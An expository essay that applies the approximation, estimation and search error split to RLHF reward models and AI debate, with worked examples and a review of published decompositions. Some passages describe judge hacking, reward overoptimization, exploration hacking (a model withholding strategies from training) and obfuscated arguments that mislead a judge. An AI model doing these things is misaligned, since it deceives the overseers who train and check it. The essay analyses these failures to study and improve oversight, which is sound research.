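# Splitting oversight failures into approximation, estimation and search error

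## Reward models, debate and the three sources of learning error

In statistical learning theory, the error of a trained model has three sources. Approximation error arises when the family of functions the model can express does not contain the right one. Estimation error arises when the model has seen too few examples to pick out the best function in that family. Optimization error, or search error, arises when the training procedure does not find the function that best fits those examples. Bottou and Bousquet (2007) wrote the three as a sum in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*.

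During much of its training, a modern language model produces outputs that an overseer scores. The overseer may be a person, a network that imitates people's preferences, or a model that judges a debate between two others. If the trained model turns out badly, the overseer may have been unable to express the right judgment or have learned from too few judgments, or training may have missed the behaviour that the overseer would have scored highest. The remedies are, respectively, a more capable overseer, more labels, and a different way of training, so it matters which cause dominates. However, applying the 2007 split to debate and similar schemes is a proposal rather than an established result.

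### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and use the choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model is called the policy in this step because training changes its probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

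Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label records the preference and nothing about its strength. Turning such labels into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, it reads

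$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it about 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer changes none of these probabilities, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

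The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it is not obvious whose reward the fitted model estimates. Training optimizes the proxy reward, which is the score the overseer gives, rather than the true reward, which is the score an answer deserves by the standard that matters. Usually nobody can observe the true reward.

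### Optimizing within a KL budget

A policy that maximizes the proxy reward without restraint can end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, and they measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes answers from the new policy, asks how many times more probable the new policy makes each of them than the old one did, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, state the whole problem in one line, with $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $\pi_0$ for the starting policy:

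$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right] \le K.$$

The number $K$ is the KL budget. RLHF implementations commonly subtract $\tau$ times the divergence from the reward instead of imposing a hard limit. The exact solution to that version multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\hat r/\tau}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it, most often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and changes the policy a little at a time. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, uses the same exact solution to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

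Best-of-n sampling requires no training of the policy. It draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to 60,000 samples per prompt and reached only about 10 nats, the unit of divergence under natural logarithms; 1,000 samples already give about 6. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is strictly an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, the best of a thousand samples is that same answer, and the divergence is zero. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization.

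Distribution shift is a second reason to limit how far the policy moves. The reward model is trained on the starting policy's answers, but as the policy trains, it writes different answers, and the reward model has to score material unlike anything in its training data. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not fix this. The reward model converges to the parameters that are most accurate on that policy's answers, but different parameters may be more accurate on later answers. The argument assumes that the network can't represent human preferences exactly, which they take to be the normal case. If it could, the same parameters would be right for both sets of answers. To correct for the shift, they refit the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output.

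### Scalable oversight and debate

All of this presumes that people can tell which of two answers is better. Research on scalable oversight addresses the cases where they cannot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Supervisors who lack the ability to judge, as in the first definition, are a different problem from a shortage of labels, as in the second, even when the two occur together.

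Oversight of answers that no human can check is hard to study because no human can check whether it worked. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the human participants but less than experts, who only grade the final answers. In their simplified version, an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. With four participants per task, the results show little more than that such experiments are feasible. Deployment is further behind. *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

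Debate is among the best-studied of these protocols. In the original game, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know every consideration about both places, because each agent has a reason to raise the one that hurts its opponent most.

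Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time, roughly the class of feasible computations, can solve only problems in the class P on its own, and problems in NP if it is given a proof to check. If the same judge hears a debate between perfect players, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains P and NP and includes perfect play in many board games. This result assumes optimal play and a judge that follows its procedure without error, and training provides neither.

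Recent experiments mostly use an asymmetric form of debate, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic examines it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a version in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies. The paper uses the verdicts to test how well debate labels answers, and does not train the debaters.

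In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to play both roles in a debate. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model's judgments in place of people's. The policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem, then a critique of that solution. A smaller judge model with fixed weights reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the proposer's turn gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic's gets 0.25. The critic therefore loses reward whenever the judge accepts a solution, even a correct one, and gains reward by persuading the judge to reject it. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by means other than being right, and both the proposer and the critic can do it.

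### The three gaps

Bottou and Bousquet start from an ordinary prediction task. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The expected risk $E(f)$ of a function $f$ is its average loss over all the cases that could arise, and the empirical risk is its average loss over the $n$ training examples. Their split compares four functions:

- $f^*$ has the lowest expected risk of all functions, without restriction.
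- $f^*_F$ has the lowest expected risk within a chosen family $F$, such as the functions that a given network can compute.
- $f_n$ has the lowest empirical risk within $F$. It is the exact minimizer on the sample.
- $\tilde f_n$ is the function that the algorithm returns, having stopped within some tolerance of that minimum.

The excess risk is the amount by which the returned function does worse than the unrestricted optimum. Averaged over the random draw of the training examples, it equals the sum of three gaps:

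$$\mathbb{E}[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)]}_{\text{search}}.$$

As algebra this is trivial, since the middle terms cancel. The split is useful because different things move each gap.

A small curve-fitting problem illustrates these errors. Suppose the true curve is $y=x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the observations are noisy, and the family contains only straight lines. The best line is $y=x-1/6$. Its mean squared distance from the curve is 1/180, or about 0.0056. This is the approximation error, and more data will not reduce it. Now suppose the line that best fits a sample of twenty noisy points matches the best line at $x=1/2$ but has a slope of 1.3 instead of 1. For this sample, the difference in slope adds 0.0075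 of estimation error.

Suppose also that the algorithm starts from a flat line at the right height and gradually tilts it towards a slope of 1.3. If it runs out of time at a slope of 0.5, search error adds 0.0133. If it stops at 1.1, the returned line is better than the exact fit by 0.0067, because the rest of the tilt would only fit noise in the twenty points. Search error can therefore be negative when it is measured by expected risk, as in Bottou and Bousquet. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-way split for neural networks but measures search error on the training sample, where it is never negative because nothing in the family can beat the exact minimizer.

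A richer family shrinks approximation error. In the example, allowing an $x^2$ term removes it. In the classical account, a richer family also increases estimation error, because a more flexible curve can follow more of the noise. With only a few points, the extra term may add more estimation error than the approximation error it removes. More examples shrink estimation error. More computing time allows a tighter tolerance and so, typically, a smaller search error, although a richer family and a larger sample both increase the computation each step requires.

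The classical rule that larger models have more estimation error is unreliable for neural networks, so a larger reward model won't necessarily have more. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2024) explains that test error often falls again once a model has grown past the size at which it can fit its training data perfectly. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had 60 million parameters for 1.2 million training images and still generalized well. The theory that Jiao and colleagues review explains part of this by bounding estimation error using the magnitude of a network's weights, rather than their number as older bounds did. Total error is still the sum of approximation, estimation and search error.

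Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if the number of examples is the binding limit, and large-scale if computing time is. In a small-scale problem, there is time to run the optimizer until search error is negligible, which leaves a tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. In a large-scale problem, it can be better to optimize roughly and use the time saved to process more examples. They compared four algorithms mathematically, for families of linear functions, and found that the two that update on one random example at a time gave the worst optimization but the best learning. By this definition, fitting a reward model to paid human comparisons is usually a small-scale problem, however large the network is, because the labels run out before computing time does.

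### A gold model in place of the truth

Measuring any of these gaps requires the true reward or a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues used another model as the substitute. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. Comparing the two scores reveals overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The setup also lets an experimenter change the size of the proxy, the number of labels or the amount of optimization while holding the other two fixed, which would be prohibitively expensive with human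 labels.

Aouad and colleagues built a larger version in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gives up to 300,000 comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues defend using a gold model in place of human annotators by arguing that a small network imitating a large one resembles a large network imitating people. The resemblance is loose, because a gold model is itself a neural network that returns one number per answer. A proxy built the same way probably imitates it more easily than it would imitate a crowd of annotators who disagree with one another. Gao and colleagues' labels also contain no noise, though Aouad and colleagues ran noisy versions too. Approximation error measured this way is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

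Debate experiments use tasks with checkable answers, and those answers stand in for the truth. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and grid puzzles. In their debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to measure the outcome but not for training, to imitate tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research.

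## Applying the three-way split to an overseer and the model it trains

Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition covers a single learner. Oversight involves two, the overseer and the policy, and the overseer's errors matter only through the policy they lead to. A small error in a reward model's score for one answer can therefore do more harm than a large error for another, if the policy comes to give the first answer every time and never gives the second. The three errors therefore need a common unit, and the natural one is the true value of the policy that each stage leads to.

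### Three gaps in the value of a policy

Write $V(\pi)$ for the average true reward of the answers that a policy $\pi$ gives, and compare only policies that the network can express within one KL budget. Let $F$ be the family of reward functions that the overseer can represent. For any reward function, the exact optimum is the policy that earns the most of that reward. If several policies tie, take the one closest to the starting policy. The split then compares four policies:

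- $\pi^*$, the ideal policy, is the exact optimum for the true reward.
- $\pi_F$ is the exact optimum for the best reward in $F$, meaning the one that best predicts an unlimited supply of human comparisons.
- $\pi_n$ is the exact optimum for the reward that developers fitted to $n$ comparisons.
- $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that training actually finds.

The shortfall of the trained policy is the sum of three gaps:

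$$V(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_F)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_F)-V(\pi_n)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_n)-V(\tilde\pi)}_{\text{search}}.$$

The middle terms cancel, as they did in the 2007 equation, so the equation holds whatever the policies are. A more capable overseer changes $F$, so it can change every policy except the ideal one. More comparisons can change only $\pi_n$ and $\tilde\pi$, and different training can change only $\tilde\pi$.

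Fitting the overseer is a search that may stop short of the best fit. The definitions count any resulting loss as part of the estimation gap, where it should usually be small because labels are scarcer than computing time. The policy network may also be too small to express the best behaviour, but this limit doesn't count as a failure of oversight because all four policies come from the same network.

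*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published analysis to this split. They also score a policy by its true reward minus a KL penalty, and they give the reward model and the policy separate families. They first assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, so that only the limits of the two families matter, and then consider a finite sample. They wanted to compare RLHF with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They don't add the errors from the two cases together, and neither case includes search error.

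Their comparison shows how moving the overseer's job to another network can change the errors. If the reward family is too limited and the policy family is rich enough, DPO reaches the ideal policy and RLHF may not, because only RLHF depends on the reward model. With a finite sample, RLHF can do better. In a simplified task where the true reward depends on $k$ out of $d$ features, the error of a separate reward model shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$, and DPO's in proportion to $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Removing the separate overseer can therefore eliminate approximation error but increase estimation error.

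Shi and colleagues also ran a small test with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, a version of DPO that collects fresh comparisons during training beat RLHF. When they instead used the true reward directly and froze half of the policy's blocks, RLHF did better.

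### Four answers and an overseer that detects only confidence

We can calculate the gaps in a small example. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the overseer can detect only whether an answer sounds confident. The table gives each answer's true value and how often each policy gives that answer.

| Answer | True value | Starting policy | Only confident answers | Only plain answers | Halfway from start to plain |
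|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Correct, confident | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, confident | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Average true value | | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Assuming a large enough KL budget, the ideal policy always gives the correct, plain answer and has a value of 10. The overseer can't single that answer out because it can only score confident answers higher, score plain answers higher, or score all four the same.

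Suppose annotators compare answers from the starting policy and choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the true values. When one answer is confident and the other is plain, the confident one wins about 62% of the time, because most confident answers are correct and most plain ones are wrong. With unlimited comparisons, the overseer therefore learns to score confident answers higher than plain ones. Both confident answers get the same score, so the exact optimum keeps them in their starting proportions of four to one. Its value is 6.8, and the approximation gap is 3.2.

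Now suppose the annotators supply only five such comparisons. In about 28% of samples of that size, plain answers win the majority, and the overseer learns to favour them. The exact optimum for that reward has a value of 4.0, so the estimation gap is 2.8. With 101 comparisons, the majority is wrong in about one in 200 samples. Increasing the number of comparisons from five to 101 therefore reduces the estimation gap, averaged over samples, from about 0.8 to about 0.01. The approximation gap stays at 3.2 however many comparisons the annotators make.

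Finally, suppose that training against this misled overseer stops halfway between the starting policy and the exact optimum. The resulting policy is worth 4.7, more than the exact optimum's 4.0, so the search gap is −0.7. The three gaps add up to 5.3, the difference between 10 and 4.7.

Stopping halfway helped only because the overseer was wrong. If most of the five comparisons had pointed the right way, stopping at the same point would have produced a policy worth 6.1 instead of 6.8. The majority is more likely to be right than wrong, so stopping early lowers the policy's value by about 0.3 on average across samples. Developers can't tell whether more training would help unless they know which case applies.

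*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example close to this one. It divides a learned reward into a part that tracks whether an answer is acceptable and a spurious part that the preference data happen to reward. In its two-point case, RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in training, because the relationship between the two parts changes between the preference data and deployment. In the four-answer example, nothing changes between training and deployment, and five unlucky comparisons are enough to take the policy from 5.4 to 4.0.

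In a variant of the example, the overseer rightly favours confidence, but training settles entirely on the wrong confident answer, which is worth 2. The approximation gap is still 3.2, the estimation gap is zero, and the search gap is 4.8. The proxy reward gives both confident answers the same score, so it does nothing to steer training to the right one. A better overseer would also have prevented this loss, so a loss in the search gap doesn't mean that only better search could have avoided it.

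Training tends to settle on one of several equally rewarded answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other. Any distribution over only correct solutions earns the same reward. But in an idealized model of training without a KL penalty, the correct solution that starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. The paper attributes this to the dynamics of optimization rather than to the reward.

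By that result, the correct confident answer should take over in the four-answer example, because it starts at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.1. The policy would then be worth 8, and the search gap would be −1.2. The variant's worse outcome requires bad luck, which the idealized model leaves out. If training settled on the first confident answer it sampled, it would pick the wrong one a fifth of the time. One run in five would lose 4.8 and the other four would gain 1.2 each, for an average of zero. The average over runs would therefore not reveal the problem, but a developer who trains a large model once gets only one of the two outcomes.

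### Which gaps can be negative

Of the three gaps, only the approximation gap, $V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_F)$, is guaranteed to be at least zero, because no permitted policy is better than the ideal one. The total is at least zero for the same reason. A negative estimation or search gap can therefore offset other losses but can't make the policy better than the ideal one.

For a single learner, estimation error can't be negative, because the benchmark function is the best one by the same measure that scores the result. In oversight, developers choose a reward function for how well it predicts comparisons, but $V$ measures the policy it produces. A reward function that predicts worse can therefore produce a better policy, so estimation error can be negative.

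Suppose annotators compare all four answers equally often, instead of in proportion to how often the starting policy produces them. Confident answers then win half of their comparisons with plain ones. With unlimited data, the overseer scores every answer the same, so the exact optimum is the starting policy, worth 5.4. The approximation gap is now 4.6, so it depends on which answers people compare as well as on what the overseer can represent. A small sample will usually favour one kind of answer by chance. If it favours confident answers, the policy is worth 6.8 and the estimation gap is −1.4; if it favours plain ones, the gap is +1.4.

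Errors don't always cancel on average, as they do in that case. A construction by Shi and colleagues has two good answers worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0, and a reward family that must score the bad answer exactly midway between the other two. With unlimited comparisons, the two good answers tie, so the bad one ties with them, and the policy gives each answer a third of the time and is right 67% of the time. If the reward favours either good answer over the other, the bad one loses probability. In one such case, the policy is right about 75% of the time, and its value after the KL penalty is 0.729, against 0.667 for the tied policy. Shi and colleagues built this example to compare RLHF with DPO, but it also bears on the estimation gap. A finite sample will nearly always favour one good answer over the other, and favouring either makes the policy right more often, so sampling error helps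 on average.

Their appendix explains where the mismatch comes from. To improve the true value of the final policy, a reward model should match the true differences in reward between answers that this policy would give. The usual method instead fits the probability of each choice between pairs of answers in the labelling data. Those probabilities level off as the difference in reward grows. A lead of five points means the better answer wins 99.3% of the time, and a lead of ten means 99.995%. The difference between those leads barely affects the fit, although it may matter a good deal for a policy that trades reward against a KL penalty.

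When the best reward in $F$ is defined by prediction, more labels can remove the estimation gap, but the gap can be negative. Defining it instead as the reward whose exact optimum has the highest true value would make the gap non-negative. Part of the gap would then remain even with unlimited labels, because a reward model fitted for prediction would still not recover that reward.

Under this definition, a richer overseer doesn't always shrink the approximation gap. In another of Shi and colleagues' constructions, adding a reward function that fits the comparisons better makes the final policy worse, because the policy family contains only very lopsided policies. The loss is tiny and the construction is artificial, but "a more capable overseer gives a better policy" is still an empirical claim that the definitions don't guarantee.

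The search gap is negative whenever going the rest of the way to the exact optimum would lower true value. By contrast, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) labels all three errors non-negative and treats a wrong objective as a separate problem. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) adds a fourth gap, between the best solution a system can represent and the best one it can reach from its starting point with the exploration and tools it has. In the oversight split, both that gap and the remaining shortfall belong to search. The distinction matters when the policy almost never samples a good answer, because more training of the same kind may then achieve little, while a different starting point or better exploration may achieve a lot.

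### The three gaps in a debate

In a debate, a policy's reward depends on what its opponent does, so a given judge has no single exact optimum. We use an equilibrium instead, which is a pair of policies where neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. $V$ becomes the average true value of the proposer's answers. The approximation gap is the shortfall that remains at equilibrium with the best judge available, and it depends on what that judge can discern when both sides argue as well as they can. The estimation gap is the further loss from fitting the judge to a limited number of judgments. The search gap is the difference in $V$ between equilibrium play and the trained debaters.

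A critic can shrink the approximation gap without any change to the judge. In a variant of the four-answer example, the judge still notices only confidence when reading alone, but can confirm an error once somebody points to it. At equilibrium, the critic exposes both wrong answers and the judge rejects them. The judge can't rank the two correct answers, so the proposer gives them in their starting proportions, one plain to two confident, which is worth about 8.7. The approximation gap falls from 3.2 to 1.3. If training ends before the critic has learned to find errors, the judge falls back on confidence, and the proposer's answers are worth 6.8, as they were with a reward model. This time 1.9 of the loss is search error, because the same judge could have reached about 8.7 with a better-trained critic.

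*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published account of what debate training must achieve. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Much of it corresponds to the three gaps, although it doesn't use the learning-theory terms.

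Buhl and colleagues' claim about search is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, but diminishing returns from further training suggest only a local one. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. One test they suggest is to freeze one debater and train the other further against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. But this test measures distance from equilibrium in the judge's reward, and converting that into $V$ requires an answer key or some other stand-in for the truth. They also note that more exploration need not lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad, which is the same point as the negative search gap. They don't yet know how to guarantee adequate exploration.

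A separate claim is that the system is mostly correct at any approximate equilibrium. This rests partly on human judgment having limited systematic error, and the proposed test is to run trial debates on questions with known answers. The claim corresponds to the approximation gap, as does the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Even when debaters with realistic limits play as well as they can, the judge can still accept a false conclusion.

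Human judges are too slow to score every training debate, so the scheme uses a model that simulates them, and Buhl and colleagues need it to match the humans closely. It could fail to do so because it is too weak to imitate people or because it saw too few of their judgments. Their claim doesn't distinguish these causes, which the three-way split separates into approximation error and estimation error. They expect random errors to average out over training, which is reasonable if a new person judges each debate. But a judge model fitted once to $n$ judgments carries the same sampling error into every debate, where the debaters can learn to exploit it. Some experiments have no estimation error to vary. Kenton and colleagues, for example, didn't fit their judge to debate verdicts at all.

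The split is less tidy for debate than for a reward model because a game can have several equilibria with different true values, so $V(\pi_F)$ may not be a single number. Buhl and colleagues require every approximate equilibrium to be mostly correct, which amounts to using the value of the worst one. If the split follows that convention, training that reaches a better equilibrium has a negative search gap, even though the search did not fail.

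The choice of equilibrium also depends on the rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The protocol calls for training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy first and the other responds to it. The protocol's guarantees hold on average, not for every question. They are compatible with $V$, which is also an average, but a good average can hide a class of questions on which the judge is reliably wrong.

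### Published decompositions of RLHF error

In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, published a three-way decomposition that resembles the one above but divides something else. Let $J$ be the average true reward minus a KL penalty over all prompts, and let $J_S$ be the same quantity over the $n$ prompts used in training. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy that does best on those $n$ prompts. They bound the shortfall by

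$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)\le\underbrace{|J(\pi^*)-J_S(\pi_S)|}_{\text{concentration}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\pi_S)-J_S(\tilde\pi)|}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{|J_S(\tilde\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)|}_{\text{generalization}}.$$

Concentration error is the difference between the best score on the training prompts and the best score overall. Optimization error is how far the trained policy's score on the training prompts falls below the best score on them. Generalization error is the difference between the trained policy's score on those prompts and its score on all prompts. The absolute values rule out negative terms, so the sum of the three is an upper bound and may exceed the actual shortfall.

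The theory rests on strong assumptions. Training uses the true reward, so there is no reward model and no fitting to comparisons. The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and the policy family contains the ideal policy. The central assumption, called feature coverage, is that the training prompts cover almost all the directions in which features can vary, and that the part they miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

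Under these assumptions, the shortfall of the best policy on the training prompts shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many prompts halve the bound. Gradient ascent for $T$ steps adds a term of order $T^{-1/4}$. A version that uses one random prompt per step needs less computation per step but adds a term of order $T^{-1/8}$. For the added term to shrink as fast as the first, the number of steps has to grow as $n^2$ for full gradient ascent and $n^4$ for the one-prompt version. With 1,000 prompts, that would be a million steps and a trillion steps, ignoring constants. These counts come from worst-case guarantees and are a poor guide to how long training takes in practice. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at about the predicted $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

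In the oversight split, all of this belongs to the search gap, because the overseer is perfect by assumption and the approximation and estimation gaps are therefore zero. The $n$ in the theorem counts prompts, not human labels. A policy that does badly on new prompts because it trained on too few falls short of the exact optimum for its reward, which is a search error. Li and colleagues in effect divide search error into finer parts.

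Training on the true reward is also why their results on longer training are so favourable. More steps tighten every part of their bound that depends on training time. They also prove that every point where gradient ascent could stop scores equally well on the training prompts, so training can't get stuck on an inferior answer. With a learned reward, the same process could steadily move a policy towards the wrong answers, as it did in the four-answer example. Li and colleagues warn that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply these guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward.

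Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include a learned reward, which they present as an advantage over Li and colleagues' analysis. Their three terms are sampling error, from using a limited number of prompts and answers; reward shift error, from the reward model's mistakes on the new policy's answers; and KL clipping error, from capping extreme probability ratios, a common way to keep training stable. Together these bound the difference between a policy's apparent score and its true score. They don't bound the policy's distance from the ideal one, so a policy that learned nothing could be poor and still have an accurate score.

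Their bound on reward shift is a product of two factors. One is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it trained on. The other measures how far the policy has moved away from those data. For a single prompt it is

$$C=\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that supplied the answers for labelling. In the four-answer example, $C$ is about 1.4 for the policy that gives only confident answers and about 3.2 for the one that gives only the wrong confident answer. If training settled on an answer that the starting policy gave once in a million times, $C$ would be 1,000, and even a very accurate reward model would come with almost no guarantee. The error factor combines what the reward model couldn't represent with what it didn't have enough labels to learn. Tang and colleagues assume that it is bounded and derive no rule for how many labels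 to collect, so their theory can't say whether a larger reward model or more labels would help more.

Other published work does separate those two errors. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Nika and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards and found that RLHF has a statistical error that shrinks with more data, plus an approximation error if the reward family doesn't contain the true reward. Nika and colleagues also analysed inexact optimization, but only for the case where the family contains the true reward.

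For RLHF, each of the three errors has a published theory, usually an upper bound that relies on assumptions removing at least one of the other errors. The proposal combines all three in one exact sum, with each term measured by the policy's true value and allowed to be positive or negative, and extends that sum to debate. The sum holds by algebra, but only experiments can show whether the gaps respond separately to better overseers, more labels and different training. This is largely untested for debate.

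## The case that the overseer's capacity is the main limit

More labels help when annotators make random mistakes, which tend to cancel, but not when every annotator misses the same flaw. The approximation gap includes these shared errors as well as the limits of the reward network. If people consistently prefer the wrong answer, the reward that best predicts their choices is wrong too, even when the network could have represented the true reward. The case for the overseer's capacity as the main limit is that this gap will grow as AI systems produce work that is harder to judge, and that neither more labels nor better training will close it.

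### Differences that evaluators don't notice

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between two answers means that they are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it may instead mean that one answer is much better and few people noticed why, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. To separate the two explanations, Xing writes the log-odds that annotators prefer one answer to another as

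$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a bias, such as a preference for familiar formats. Bradley–Terry still recovers the true reward up to scale if $\beta$ is the same for every pair and there is no bias, but it may not if attention varies between pairs.

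In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, with C's faults being easier to see next to B than next to A. The majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs come up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted model ranks B first, and collecting more comparisons only makes this wrong ranking more certain.

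A more flexible model of the annotator doesn't solve the problem. For any reward and any levels of attention, setting the bias on each pair to $\eta=\ell-\beta\Delta$ reproduces the observed choices exactly, so no number of comparisons alone can show which reward is right. This result allows a separate bias for every pair, but real biases probably follow patterns, and a model that required them to would rule out many of the alternatives. With no bias, the majority choice on each pair reveals which answer is better, but not by how much.

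Even then, low attention greatly increases the number of labels needed. To decide which of two answers is better, when the difference is $\delta$ and the acceptable error rate is $a$, a learner needs at least $4(1-2a)^2/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ labels. For a difference of one point and a 5% error rate, that is 324 labels at $\beta=0.1$ and 32,400 at $\beta=0.01$. This part of the problem is estimation error, since enough labels would fix it unless $\beta=0$.

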